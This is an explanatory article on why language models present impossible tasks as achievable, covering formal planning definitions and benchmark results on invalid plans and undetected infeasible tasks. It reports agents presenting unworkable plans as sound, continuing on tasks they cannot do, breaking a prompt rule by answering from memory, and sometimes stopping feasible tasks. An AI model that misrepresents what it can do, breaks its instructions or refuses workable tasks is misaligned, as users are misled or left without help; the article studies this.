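# Hallucinated feasibility: why language models write plans that cannot work, and why checking them is costly

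## What does it mean for a plan to be feasible?

Hallucinated feasibility occurs when a language model presents a task as achievable, usually by writing a plan for it, but the plan or the task itself cannot succeed. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, readily write plans such as itineraries, project schedules, repair instructions and computer commands. Some also work as agents, meaning that software around the model carries out the steps as the model writes them. Much of the research on language models' plans uses the exact meaning that "feasible" has in automated planning, an older branch of AI research that builds programs to search for sequences of actions.

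In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. On April 1, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model announced that it would deliver products to customers "in person", wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees pointed out that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry anything. The message was coherent, and a human shopkeeper could have done what it promised. The model was writing as though it were human at the time, and Anthropic does not know what caused this, so the case is not evidence of how often such things happen.

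### A truck, a package and a road

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) explains planning with a delivery problem, slightly simplified here. A truck and a package are in Paris, the package has to get to London, and in this example a road connects the two cities. The plan has three steps: load the package, drive to London, and unload the package.

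A planning task consists of states, actions, a starting state and a goal. A state is a complete description of the situation, which here means the locations of the truck and the package. The truck can be in two places and the package in three (Paris, London or on the truck), so there are six states. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action is possible, and effects, which are true afterwards. Driving to London has two preconditions, that the truck is in Paris and that a road connects Paris to London, and its effect is that the truck is in London. Loading requires the truck and the package to be in the same city. The goal is that the package is in London, wherever the truck is, so two of the six states satisfy it.

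The standard language for describing planning problems is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL description consists of a domain file and a task file. The domain file defines the types of object, their possible relationships and the available actions. The task file lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal.

In symbols, following Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, a planning task is a tuple

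$$\Pi = \langle S, A, \gamma, s_0, G \rangle$$

where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $s_0$ the starting state and $G \subseteq S$ the set of goal states. The remaining symbol, $\gamma$, is a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. It is a partial function, and this is where the preconditions come in: $\gamma(s, a)$ has a value only if the preconditions of $a$ hold in $s$. A plan is a sequence of actions $\langle a_1, \ldots, a_T \rangle$, and running it produces the states $s_t = \gamma(s_{t-1}, a_t)$.

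A plan is executable if every step is possible when it comes up, that is, if $\gamma(s_{t-1}, a_t)$ has a value for every $t$. A plan is valid if it is executable and ends in the goal, so that $s_T \in G$. A task is solvable if at least one valid plan exists. Otherwise the task is infeasible, or "unsolvable" in formal planning.

So "load, drive" is executable but not valid, because it leaves the package on the truck in London. "Drive, load, unload" is not even executable, because once the truck has driven to London, the package it is supposed to load is still in Paris.

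Now take away the road. Driving is no longer possible from anywhere, and all that remains is loading and unloading the package in Paris. From the starting state this leads to exactly two states, one with the package on the ground and one with the package on the truck. Neither is a goal state, so no plan of any length is valid. (With six states anyone can check this by hand; proving the same thing for a task of realistic size is much harder.)

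The plan "Load the package, drive to London, unload the package" is as easy to write when there is no road to London as when there is one. In both cases the wording is the same, the sentences are grammatical, and the steps are in a sensible order. Someone who has only the text cannot tell whether the road exists, because a plan's feasibility depends on circumstances that its text need not mention.

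A small change can make a solvable task unsolvable. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues built the unsolvable tasks in their benchmark by making such changes. In a logistics task, they removed the only truck in the destination city. In a server load-balancing task, they lowered one server's capacity below the demand it had to absorb. In a block-stacking puzzle, they asked for a cyclic tower, in which the blocks would have to rest on one another in a circle. The cyclic tower is clearly impossible once someone draws it, but the missing truck is harder to notice because only one line is absent from a long and otherwise routine description.

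### Three ways for a plan to go wrong

The simplest failure is a bad plan for a task that can be done. "Drive, load, unload" is an example, and putting the steps in the right order fixes it. The promise of the blazer and tie is arguably another. Anthropic had told the model in its instructions that it was a digital agent and that people at Andon Labs, the company's partner in the experiment, could do physical work for it at an hourly rate. The model may therefore have been able to get a product to a customer by asking Andon Labs to deliver it. But if the goal was for the model itself to deliver the product "in person", no plan would have worked.

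Writing any plan for a task that cannot be done is a different failure, and revising the plan does not help. Someone who asks the model to fix the roadless delivery plan will get another plan, perhaps a more detailed one, and it will fail as well. The only correct answer is that the task cannot be done under the stated conditions.

These two failures are easy to confuse because they can look identical when a plan fails. Planning researchers check plans with a validator, a program that runs a plan against a formal model of the task and reports the first step that fails. Suppose it runs the three-step plan and stops at the drive, because no road leads from Paris to London. The report would be the same even if a second route through Calais made the task possible. A failed step shows that the plan doesn't work, but not whether another plan would.

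The feasibility of some plans depends on facts missing from the request. Suppose someone asks how to get a package to London without mentioning whether there is money for fuel, whether the driver has permission to take the truck abroad, or whether the item is in stock in Paris. This request fits many planning tasks, and "load, drive, unload" is valid for only some of them. A model that writes out the plan without comment has in effect assumed one of the favourable tasks. Answering "impossible" would be just as unfounded. It is more helpful to ask about the missing facts or to give a plan with its assumptions stated.

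Researchers classify these cases differently. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a test of hallucination in agents, separates "unachievable goal states", where a reasonable-looking goal does not fit the environment, from "ill-specified instructions", where the gaps or ambiguities in a request become apparent only once the agent starts work. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts missing information as a kind of unsolvable task, along with contradictory constraints, images that the model cannot access and tools that the researchers have removed. It requires the model to reject all of these requests. This rule is reasonable for an agent that has nobody to ask, but it seems too coarse for a chatbot, since a request that lacks only a budget figure may become feasible once the user supplies it.

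### Impossible with what?

Whether a plan is feasible always depends on the tools, money and time available. A truck cannot make the delivery without a road between the cities, but the delivery becomes feasible with a cargo plane and an airport in each city. In the logistics tasks of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, trucks stay within their own city and planes carry packages between cities, so a missing road between cities would make no difference, but a missing truck in the destination city would make delivery impossible.

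Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, define a task as infeasible when the capabilities it needs are unavailable under the current tools and environment. Their standard example is a payment task for an agent that has lost access to the payment service. To produce many such tasks, they ran several models on feasible tasks, noted which tools every successful run had used, and removed those tools without changing the user's request. People checked a sample of 283 of the resulting tasks and confirmed over 94% as infeasible. Removing these tools doesn't guarantee infeasibility, because a task may still be possible without a tool that every successful run used.

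Deadlines enter the definition in work on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn to act by trial and error. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, study agents that imagine a future state, which they call a target, and then try to reach it. Write $D_\pi(s, g)$ for the number of steps that an agent with policy $\pi$ (its rule for choosing actions) needs to get from state $s$ to target $g$. The target is feasible within $\tau$ steps if

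$$p(D_\pi(s, g) \le \tau) > 0,$$

that is, if the agent has any chance of arriving in time. Feasibility then depends on where the agent starts, how it behaves and how long it has. With the road in place, the delivery to London is feasible with a limit of three steps and infeasible with a limit of two. Money can work in the same way: if the road has a toll that exceeds the budget, the truck might as well have no road.

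Zhao and colleagues also distinguish targets that do not exist in the environment from targets that exist but cannot be reached from the current state. In one of their test games, an agent that has picked up a sword can never put it down, so a plan that passes through a state without the sword cannot work for that agent, although an agent that has not yet found the sword could follow it. A household-robot example from *HEAL* (2025) involves a target that does not exist. The task was to arrange some chairs and set a table, and a model set the goal of having a chair in the state "ARRANGED". The system only allowed a chair to be clean, free, grabbed or occupied, so no sequence of actions could reach that goal.

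These definitions are looser than ordinary speech because any probability of success above zero counts. A plan to pay for the truck by winning a lottery is feasible by the formula, though no sensible manager would approve it. The definitions are also stricter, because they require a full list of actions and preconditions, which everyday requests rarely include. Somebody has to decide which constraints are hard, since a budget or deadline can sometimes change but the distance to London cannot. An answer that something cannot be done is most useful when it names the constraint that rules it out, because the person asking may be able to change it.

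### How this differs from a wrong fact

"Hallucination", applied to language models, usually means a false statement that sounds plausible. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a prompt that asked DeepSeek-V3 for a person's birthday, but only if the model knew it. On three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. Each answer is false on its own, and one reliable record of the birthday is enough to show it.

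A plan can fail because it contains a wrong fact or because its steps don't fit together. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1635* (2026) concerns a couple who wanted to watch the sunset from Mount Misen, in Japan, and reportedly relied on ChatGPT for the plan. The itinerary allegedly gave 5:30 p.m. as the time of the last ropeway down, but by the time they got to the top, the ropeway had stopped running. If ChatGPT had given the correct closing time but still scheduled the ride down for after sunset, every fact in the itinerary would have been right and the couple would still have missed the ropeway. Checking each sentence separately would not have caught the problem, because the fault would have been in how the steps fit together.

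Many sentences in a plan, such as "Drive to London", are instructions, which cannot be true or false. But a plan also asserts, usually implicitly, that someone who follows the steps in the given order will reach the goal. In hallucinated feasibility, that assertion is false.

Whether this should be called "hallucination" is debatable. Sun and colleagues reserve the word for fabricated facts and invented intermediate results, and they count violated constraints and missing prerequisites as separate types of error. Zhang and colleagues define hallucinated actions as the subset of wrong actions that come from fabricated or misperceived information. On their account, an agent that tries to walk before standing up has only planned badly. "Drive, load, unload" is an ordinary mistake by either definition. "Hallucinated feasibility" is a descriptive phrase, not a standard technical term. It is deliberately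 broader than either definition because the person who receives the plan sees the same confident text whatever caused the error.

Researchers use several other terms for this problem. *Recognizing Limits* (2024), which claims to be the first study to define and categorise tasks that language models cannot do, calls them infeasible tasks, while planning researchers prefer "unsolvable". Zhao and colleagues use "hallucinated targets" and, in one passage, "delusions of feasibility", which is probably the closest existing wording to "hallucinated feasibility". In *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, a study of robots, Soh and Lim (2026) define an action hallucination as an action that breaks physical or environmental constraints, such as moving an arm through a solid obstacle. They define a plan hallucination as a sequence of actions that breaks such constraints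 or fails to reach the goal. These terms correspond closely to a non-executable step and an invalid plan. However, Soh and Lim concentrate on tasks that have a solution, so their results do not measure whether a robot would recognise a task that it cannot do.

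## How often do models write plans that cannot be carried out?

In 2023, language models usually wrote plans that could not be carried out, even for simple tasks. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues gave planning tasks to several OpenAI models and checked the answers with a validator. GPT-4 did best, but on average only about 12% of its plans were valid. In Blocksworld, a standard test in which the planner has to restack blocks on a table, about 34% of its plans for three to five blocks worked. People did much better on the same kind of puzzle. When the researchers replaced the names of the actions and objects with misleading or random words, GPT-4's success rate fell below 10%. They suggested that earlier work had looked more promising because much of it used tasks such as planning a wedding or a menu, where nobody executes the plan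 and people tend to assume that a plausible one would work.

### Tasks with written rules

That result no longer holds for newer models. Corrêa and colleagues took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs, and generated 45 new tasks in each, 360 in all. The domains include running an elevator, coordinating planetary rovers and making sandwiches for children with allergies. New tasks made it less likely that a model could recall a published solution. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it could not run a search program. A task counted as solved only if the answer contained a plan that passed the validator VAL.

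For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners, which are programs that search systematically for a valid plan, with a limit of 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. They also gave the models a second version of every task, in which they replaced every name, such as "drive" or "truck", with a random string. This removes the meaning of the names but keeps the structure of the problem, so a classical planner performs exactly as before.

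| Program | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with scrambled names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68% of the tasks with ordinary names. The gap between this and GPT-4's 12% understates the progress, because the new tasks are far harder. Some have hundreds of blocks, and GPT-5 wrote a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator task.

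The scrambled tasks show how much the models depend on familiar words. GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer tasks when they were scrambled, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised well-known puzzles under their new names. For example, it could identify Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, from the structure of the rules alone. But it recognised puzzles in only four of the eight domains. In the other four, it solved 134 scrambled tasks compared with 141 ordinary ones without ever identifying the puzzle, so recognition can't account for most of its success.

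Results vary widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 sandwich tasks, compared with 23 for Scorpion Maidu, but it solved only 16 of the rover tasks, compared with Scorpion Maidu's 31. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models do especially well when a plan repeats the same pattern of actions many times. A model's overall success rate is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on an unfamiliar kind of task, even one with fully specified rules.

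### What is wrong with the failed plans?

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 ordinary tasks, or 32%. The share of tasks with invalid plans can be no higher than that and may be lower, because an answer with no plan also counts as a failure. Corrêa and colleagues do not report how many failures were of that kind. On some of the scrambled tasks, Gemini's reasoning reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which could leave a task without an answer.

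Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, counted missing plans separately. They tested nine models, the newest from early 2025, on 93 tasks relevant to robotics, such as mixing drinks and tidying a house. The two best, GPT-o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking, each solved 63.4%. Two Gemini models sometimes reached their length limit before they had written a plan. GPT-o1 sometimes concluded that no solution existed, probably wrongly in most cases, since a classical planner solved all but two of the tasks. A robot could have executed 73% of the steps GPT-o1 planned, but only 14% of those planned by Llama 405B Instruct, the weakest model on this measure.

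The October 2026 study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues describes the failures more exactly. Its benchmark has 40 solvable tasks, which the models read as ordinary prose. It uses a PDDL version that the models never see to check whether each step is possible. The researchers tested four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite) with six prompting methods. They deliberately chose older models without long reasoning, because other researchers had designed the prompting methods for models of that kind. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but the study still helps show how plans break.

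When the models had to write the whole plan in advance, the best result was 31 out of 40 tasks (77.5%), from GPT-4o with a prompt that first asked it to think step by step. Most other combinations of model and prompt did far worse. With the four models pooled, between 46% and 64% of the advance plans contained at least one impossible step, depending on the prompting method. These plans made up 89% of all failures. Plans that were executable but missed the goal were much rarer, at 2.5% to 9%.

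### Does this still happen with current models?

The most recent evidence comes from *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* by Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), who have since updated it with plans generated between June and September 2026. They tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 6 Sol, on five sets of 100 problems with four prompt formats. Claude Opus 4.8 produced a valid plan 54% of the time and GPT 6 Sol 52%. Across all eight models, 58.3% of the invalid plans broke a rule at the first action.

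These results look worse than Corrêa and colleagues', but they depend so heavily on the prompt format that they probably don't measure planning ability alone. On the harder Blocksworld problems, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 90% when it received the task in PDDL but none with two of the prose formats, even though it solved every three-block problem with those same formats. Since it could solve small problems from prose and larger ones from PDDL, its zero scores probably don't mean that it can't plan with more than three blocks when they are described in prose.

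On three-block Blocksworld and a logistics domain together, o4-mini, an older model from 2025, had a success rate of 91%. GPT 6 Sol solved all of the three-block problems but only 25% of the logistics ones. A mismatch between how newer models phrase their plans and how the software reads them seems a more likely explanation than a large decline in their ability to plan deliveries. The researchers also had to discard 5,479 of the 16,000 plans they expected, because the model gave no answer, ran out of time or wrote something the software could not interpret.

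Another reason not to apply the 58.3% figure to the best models is that four of the eight models produced a large share of the invalid plans. These four were small open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families, with success rates of 5% to 11%.

GPT 6 Sol's failures look different from those of the older models. In an elevator domain, 99% of its plans were executable but only 53% were valid. In a satellite-scheduling domain, the figures were 97% and 39%. A validator that checked only for impossible steps would have passed nearly all of these plans. If the pattern is real, current models have largely stopped writing impossible steps in these domains and more often write possible steps that don't achieve the goal. The prompt format may be partly responsible here too, since a model that misreads the goal would produce the same pattern.

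### Acting one step at a time

In Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' experiments, models did worse when acting step by step than when planning in advance, even though they could inspect the situation between steps. The same four models attempted the same 40 tasks through an interface with separate commands for inspecting the current state and for changing it. An impossible action ended the attempt. GPT-4o had the best result in both settings, completing 16 of the 40 tasks (40%) step by step, compared with 77.5% when planning in advance.

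A simple construction proves that the interface itself did not cause the drop. An agent can retrieve everything in the written task description with four inspection commands, write the same complete plan it would have written in advance, and then execute the steps in order. If it is allowed enough commands, this agent does at least as well as the advance planner. The limits in the experiment were high enough for every advance plan that had succeeded, so the agents could have worked this way, but they mostly did not.

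The agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions included advice to check when unsure. In 58% of the attempts that included any action, the agent never checked at all. Impossible actions ended about two thirds of the attempts on solvable tasks. Adding a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action, made almost no difference to this. The critic had only the same history as the agent and could not inspect the state.

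Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the agents probably did worse because they committed to each action before they had a complete plan, relying on outdated beliefs about the situation. Too little checking can't fully explain the result, because a model that plans in advance doesn't check anything either, and it still did better.

The benchmark ends an attempt after one impossible action, but most software returns an error message when a command fails, and the agent can try something else. The 40% figure is therefore probably too pessimistic for an agent that edits files. It is a better guide to actions that are hard to undo, such as discharging a hospital patient, which is one of the actions in the benchmark.

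### Movements that are physically impossible

In all of these tasks, somebody has written down what each action requires, but a model that controls a robot may have learned the physical constraints on its movements only from examples. Soh and Lim study vision-language-action models, which convert camera images and a written instruction into movements. Other researchers have observed such models trying to grasp through solid objects. Soh and Lim argue that more training data cannot eliminate some of these errors, because the errors result from the way many of the models generate movements.

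Suppose a robot has to reach a microwave on the far side of a kitchen island and can go left or right. A typical model converts a set of random numbers into a path, and some sets lead left while others lead right. The conversion is continuous, so a small change in the numbers changes the path only slightly. If the numbers change gradually from a set that leads left to one that leads right, the path also changes gradually, and somewhere in between it runs into the island. The model always has some chance of drawing those in-between numbers, so if it uses both routes, it will sometimes produce a path that runs into the island.

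Soh and Lim also calculate a minimum for how often this must happen. It depends on the ratio of two quantities. One is $W$, the width of the band of impossible movements around each group of possible ones. The other is $L$, the fastest rate at which the movement can change as the random numbers change. In the simplest case, with two routes that the robot takes equally often and the same limit $L$ everywhere, their formula reduces to

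$$H \ge 2\,\Phi(W/L) - 1,$$

where $H$ is the probability of an impossible movement and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $W/L$ is 0.1, at least 8% of the movements are impossible. If it is 0.01, the minimum is 0.8%. A wider obstacle makes the problem worse, and so does a smoother model, which is awkward because engineers usually want smooth behaviour.

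The model can avoid these errors by always going left, but then it gets stuck if something blocks the left-hand route. A better solution is to choose left or right first, as a separate, discrete decision, and then generate the path. The argument does not apply to models built that way, or to situations where all the possible movements form a single connected group. Soh and Lim support the argument with small experiments in which the rate of impossible movements could rise roughly in proportion to the number of separate routes the model covered. These experiments are evidence for the mechanism, but they do not estimate how often a working robot attempts something impossible.

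### Trips that nobody could take

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a travel-planning benchmark with 533 trips that can be planned successfully. Agents search an invented but internally consistent database of flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars in 375 cities, then submit an itinerary. A program scores the itinerary against fixed rules: every flight and hotel must exist, each visit must fall within opening hours, there must be enough time to get from one place to the next, and the total cost must stay within the budget. Many requests also mention the kind of traveller, such as a family with children or a disabled person. The hotel and other bookings must then have suitable facilities, even though the request doesn't list them.

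GPT-5.6 did best of the 15 models tested, meeting every requirement on 46.2% of the solvable trips. The median model did so on 6.6%. GPT-5.6 passed the checks on opening hours and travel times more often, on 86.3% of tasks. It still failed to produce an itinerary that a traveller could follow on about one task in seven, even though the agents had a free tool that calculated travel times exactly as the scoring program did.

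Other models did far worse on these checks. On 94.6% of tasks, every flight, hotel and attraction that DeepSeek-V3.2 named was in the database. But it passed the checks on opening hours and travel times on only 14.1% of tasks, because the steps in its plans often did not fit together.

Most of GPT-5.6's remaining failures came from unstated needs, which it missed on 53.7% of the tasks where they applied. Whether such a plan is infeasible depends on the traveller. A hotel without suitable facilities can make a trip impossible for a disabled person, whereas a luxury traveller would only be disappointed by an ordinary hotel. The benchmark counts both as failures, so 46.2% is the share of plans that were fully satisfactory, and the share that were feasible may be higher.

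Because the database is invented, Qi and colleagues can prove that every trip in this group has a solution, and they supply a perfect itinerary for each. Real timetables change and real websites contain errors, which would make planning harder. But each agent could make only 15 database calls and submissions, and a real assistant could make planning easier by asking the traveller what they need.

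### Research ideas that looked better on paper

Many plans cannot be checked against a database, and the only way to find out whether they work is to try them. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) did this with ideas for research projects on language models. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, higher than ideas written by researchers. For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea, assigned at random from within their chosen topics, without knowing whether a person or the AI had written it.

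Humans wrote 19 of the ideas and the AI wrote 24. The researchers had three months, and they spent an average of 113 hours on a human idea and 94 hours on an AI idea. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Each wrote a short paper on the results. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas had come from, scored the finished projects. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

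| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four criteria. The AI's ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The study therefore supports the claim that the AI's ideas looked better on paper than they turned out to be, but it does not establish that they were worse than the human ideas.

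It also does not show that the ideas were impossible. Of the 66 people who signed up, only one stopped because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the others who dropped out had personal reasons. In formal planning terms, nearly all of the ideas were executable, but many were not valid, in the loose sense that the researchers followed the steps and the method did not bring the promised improvement. The first reviewers had often assumed that it would, because they had no results.

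Six of the AI's 24 ideas did include an impractical step, which was to recruit people, such as experts or native speakers, to judge a model's output. The researchers who carried out these ideas used automatic scoring instead, to save time and money. None of the 19 human ideas needed that change. In at least one case the impractical step had helped the idea's score, because a reviewer had praised the planned work with native speakers as a potentially major contribution. After the researchers removed it, another review criticised the project for having no human evaluation. These six ideas do not explain the overall result, because the AI's scores still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas when Si and colleagues left them out.

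### How far do the written rules matter?

The research ideas came from a 2024 system using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so comparing their falling scores with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 245 solved tasks does not show whether models plan better when the rules are written down. GPT-4.1, which is newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved only 20 of the 360 competition tasks. A current model might also propose better research.

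The travel results provide a fairer comparison because they come from one model planning the same set of trips. GPT-5.6 broke the travel-time rule, which it could check with a tool, on 13.3% of the tasks where the rule applied. It missed the traveller's unstated needs on 53.7%. These results support the more limited conclusion that current models are strong planners when the constraints are explicit but less dependable when they have to infer them. Requests for a project schedule or a repair usually leave some constraints out, so a success rate from a planning competition probably overestimates how well models will handle them, though we don't yet know by how much.

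## Can models tell when a task cannot be done?

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues created ten unsolvable tasks, two in each of their benchmark's five domains, by making small changes such as removing the destination city's only truck. In one, a robot has to move balls, but at the start neither of its grippers is free and neither holds a ball, so it can never pick one up. The instructions always included a way to answer that a task was unsolvable.

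The models correctly said that no plan existed in 32 of 360 attempts on unsolvable tasks, a detection rate of 8.9%. Many of these detections came from the gripper task. When the models wrote whole plans in advance, they recognised that task as unsolvable in 13 of 24 attempts, but they recognised the other nine unsolvable tasks in only 9 of 216. The models made the opposite mistake, claiming that a solvable task had no plan (false abstention), in only one of 1,440 attempts.

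Both numbers are needed, because a program that answered "impossible" to everything would have a perfect detection rate. Nearly all of these models' errors were failures to recognize unsolvable tasks. They were right 32 of the 33 times they called a task unsolvable, but when they didn't, that was almost no evidence that the task could be done. A fifth of all attempts were on unsolvable tasks, and the share was still 18.6% among attempts in which the model did not call the task unsolvable.

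These were older models without long reasoning, but early reasoning models were not much better. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite a test in which o1-preview, from 2024, recognised 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems. *Scaling LLM Planning* (Kang, 2025) tested open models on 2,296 simple workflow problems and found that all the models had difficulty identifying the problems with no plan. Llama 3.3 70B had the best overall score, largely because it was better at this than the others. The much larger Llama 3.1 405B did best on the solvable problems but was worse than Llama 3.3 70B at recognising the unsolvable ones.

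None of this settles whether the models failed to notice the problem or noticed it and wrote a plan anyway.

### Agents that lose a tool

Cheng and colleagues studied a simpler kind of impossibility in May 2026, in which an agent lacks a tool that it needs. Their method, FeasiGen, started from 2,327 tasks in four existing benchmarks, which include customer service for shops and airlines, and compared successful runs by GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. If $S^{(j)}$ is the set of tools that model $j$ used and $T$ is the set of all available tools, then the critical tools are

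$$C = \bigcap_j S^{(j)},$$

and the agent under test receives only $T \setminus C$. Suppose one model buys a ticket with the search, price and payment tools, and another with only the catalogue and payment tools. Payment is the only tool in both sets, so FeasiGen removes it. The researchers kept the tasks that all the models had completed using the same critical tools, which left 1,036.

They then gave these tasks to nine models, with a prompt that told the model to assess feasibility before doing anything else. If a required tool was missing, it had to reply with the word STOP and a brief explanation. The prompt forbade it to use its own knowledge in place of the tool or to attempt a workaround with unrelated tools. The false continue rate is the share of infeasible tasks on which the agent went ahead:

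$$\text{FCR} = P(\text{agent continues} \mid \text{task is infeasible}).$$

The share of infeasible tasks that a model went ahead with is one minus its detection rate. Averaged over the four benchmarks, this share ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which completed more of the original tasks than any other model, went ahead with 54.6% of the infeasible ones. Infeasible customer-service tasks were the hardest to detect, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash went ahead with 99.1% of them. This may be because customer-service tasks involve long chains of tools and several turns of conversation.

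Runs that went ahead and failed also used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as runs that stopped early, depending on the model. GPT-5.5 averaged about 6,000 tokens when it went ahead and failed, and about 1,300 when it stopped early.

Larger models were not reliably better. In the Qwen3.5 family, the rate fell from 73.9% for the smallest model to 44.7% for the largest, but the 27-billion-parameter model did better than the 35- and 122-billion ones. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the 405-billion version did considerably worse than the 70-billion one. Switching reasoning on lowered the rate by 14.6 percentage points for two mid-sized Qwen models but raised it from 40.0% to 44.7% for the largest. With reasoning on, the largest model tended to offer suggestions, such as external services the user could try, whereas with reasoning off it said that it had no suitable tool.

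The measure counts an answer as continuing unless it contains STOP or an equivalent phrase. This is a weakness, because a user who receives a list of outside services to try may well understand that the agent couldn't do the job.

"Infeasible" here means only that the task cannot be done with the given tools. Cheng and colleagues checked 100 cases in which an agent had apparently completed an infeasible task, and in 91 the agent had written a final answer without calling any of the required tools. They suspect that the models had memorised answers from the public benchmarks. These models broke the rule against using their own knowledge, but a user might still have received a correct answer. It is unclear how often the answers were correct, because the paper's counts of tasks "correctly completed" without the critical tools are identical to its counts of false continues (e.g. 223 for GPT-5.5).

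Some of the tasks were feasible after all, including 15 of the 283 that people checked. In eight of these, another tool could do the missing tool's job, such as a search engine after FeasiGen had removed the dictionary. In two others, the request already contained the information that the missing tool would have looked up.

### Does a separate planner help?

The largest improvement came from dividing the work between two models. A planner broke the task down and identified what it required, and an executor then called the tools. The table compares each model's false continue rate working alone with its rate as the planner in such a pair.

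| Model | Working alone | As planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 12.6–17.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 15.8–19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 2.6–4.1% |

The best pair, with Qwen3.5-122B as planner and GPT-OSS-120B as executor, continued on only 2.6% of the infeasible tasks. The average rate was 49.4% for the nine single models and 11.9% for the eight pairs. Cheng and colleagues write in their introduction that the average fell from 54.6% to 17.5%, but 54.6% is the rate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone, and 17.5% is the rate for one pair, GPT-5.5 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as executor.

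Cheng and colleagues ran the pairs only on infeasible tasks, so their results don't show how often the pairs would stop on feasible ones. A planner that stopped every time would have scored a perfect 0%. The appendix gives each pair a combined score for both kinds of task, but for feasible tasks it uses the executor's success rate when working alone, which in effect assumes that the planner never stops a feasible task. For single models, the combined score counts a wrongful stop as a failure but does not separate it from other failures.

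The best pair probably stopped on some tasks that it could have completed. If about 5% of the tasks were feasible, a perfect agent would have continued on about 5% of them, rather than 2.6%. Allowing for sampling error, the true share of feasible tasks is between roughly 3% and 9%, so even the low end is above 2.6%. The ban on workarounds may account for a few of the stops on feasible tasks.

Still, Qwen3.5-122B went from one of the worst results to the best without any change to the model. It could detect many missing tools that it had ignored when working alone, unless it was stopping almost indiscriminately.

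### Asked only whether it is possible

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, tested more directly whether a model can recognise an impossible task and still accept it. They gave 12 recent models engineering problems that break a known physical limit. In one kind, the load on a steel beam is greater than the load at which the beam collapses. In the other, a turbine disk spins faster than the speed at which it bursts. Two independent methods calculated each limit $c$, and the researchers set the stated load or speed $d$ at a chosen margin

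$$m = \frac{d}{c} - 1,$$

so that $m = 0.3$ means 30% beyond the limit. The model had to return several quantities and a status, either "solved" or "cannot solve". In the main test there were 38 impossible designs and 38 possible ones. The table gives results for six of the models.

| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) | Possible designs wrongly rejected (of 38) |
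|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The two best models made no mistakes. In another set, they rejected all 32 impossible designs, even though some of the loads and speeds were only 0.01% beyond the limit, and they did not reject any feasible ones. For problems like these, the strongest current models can tell when a task cannot be done.

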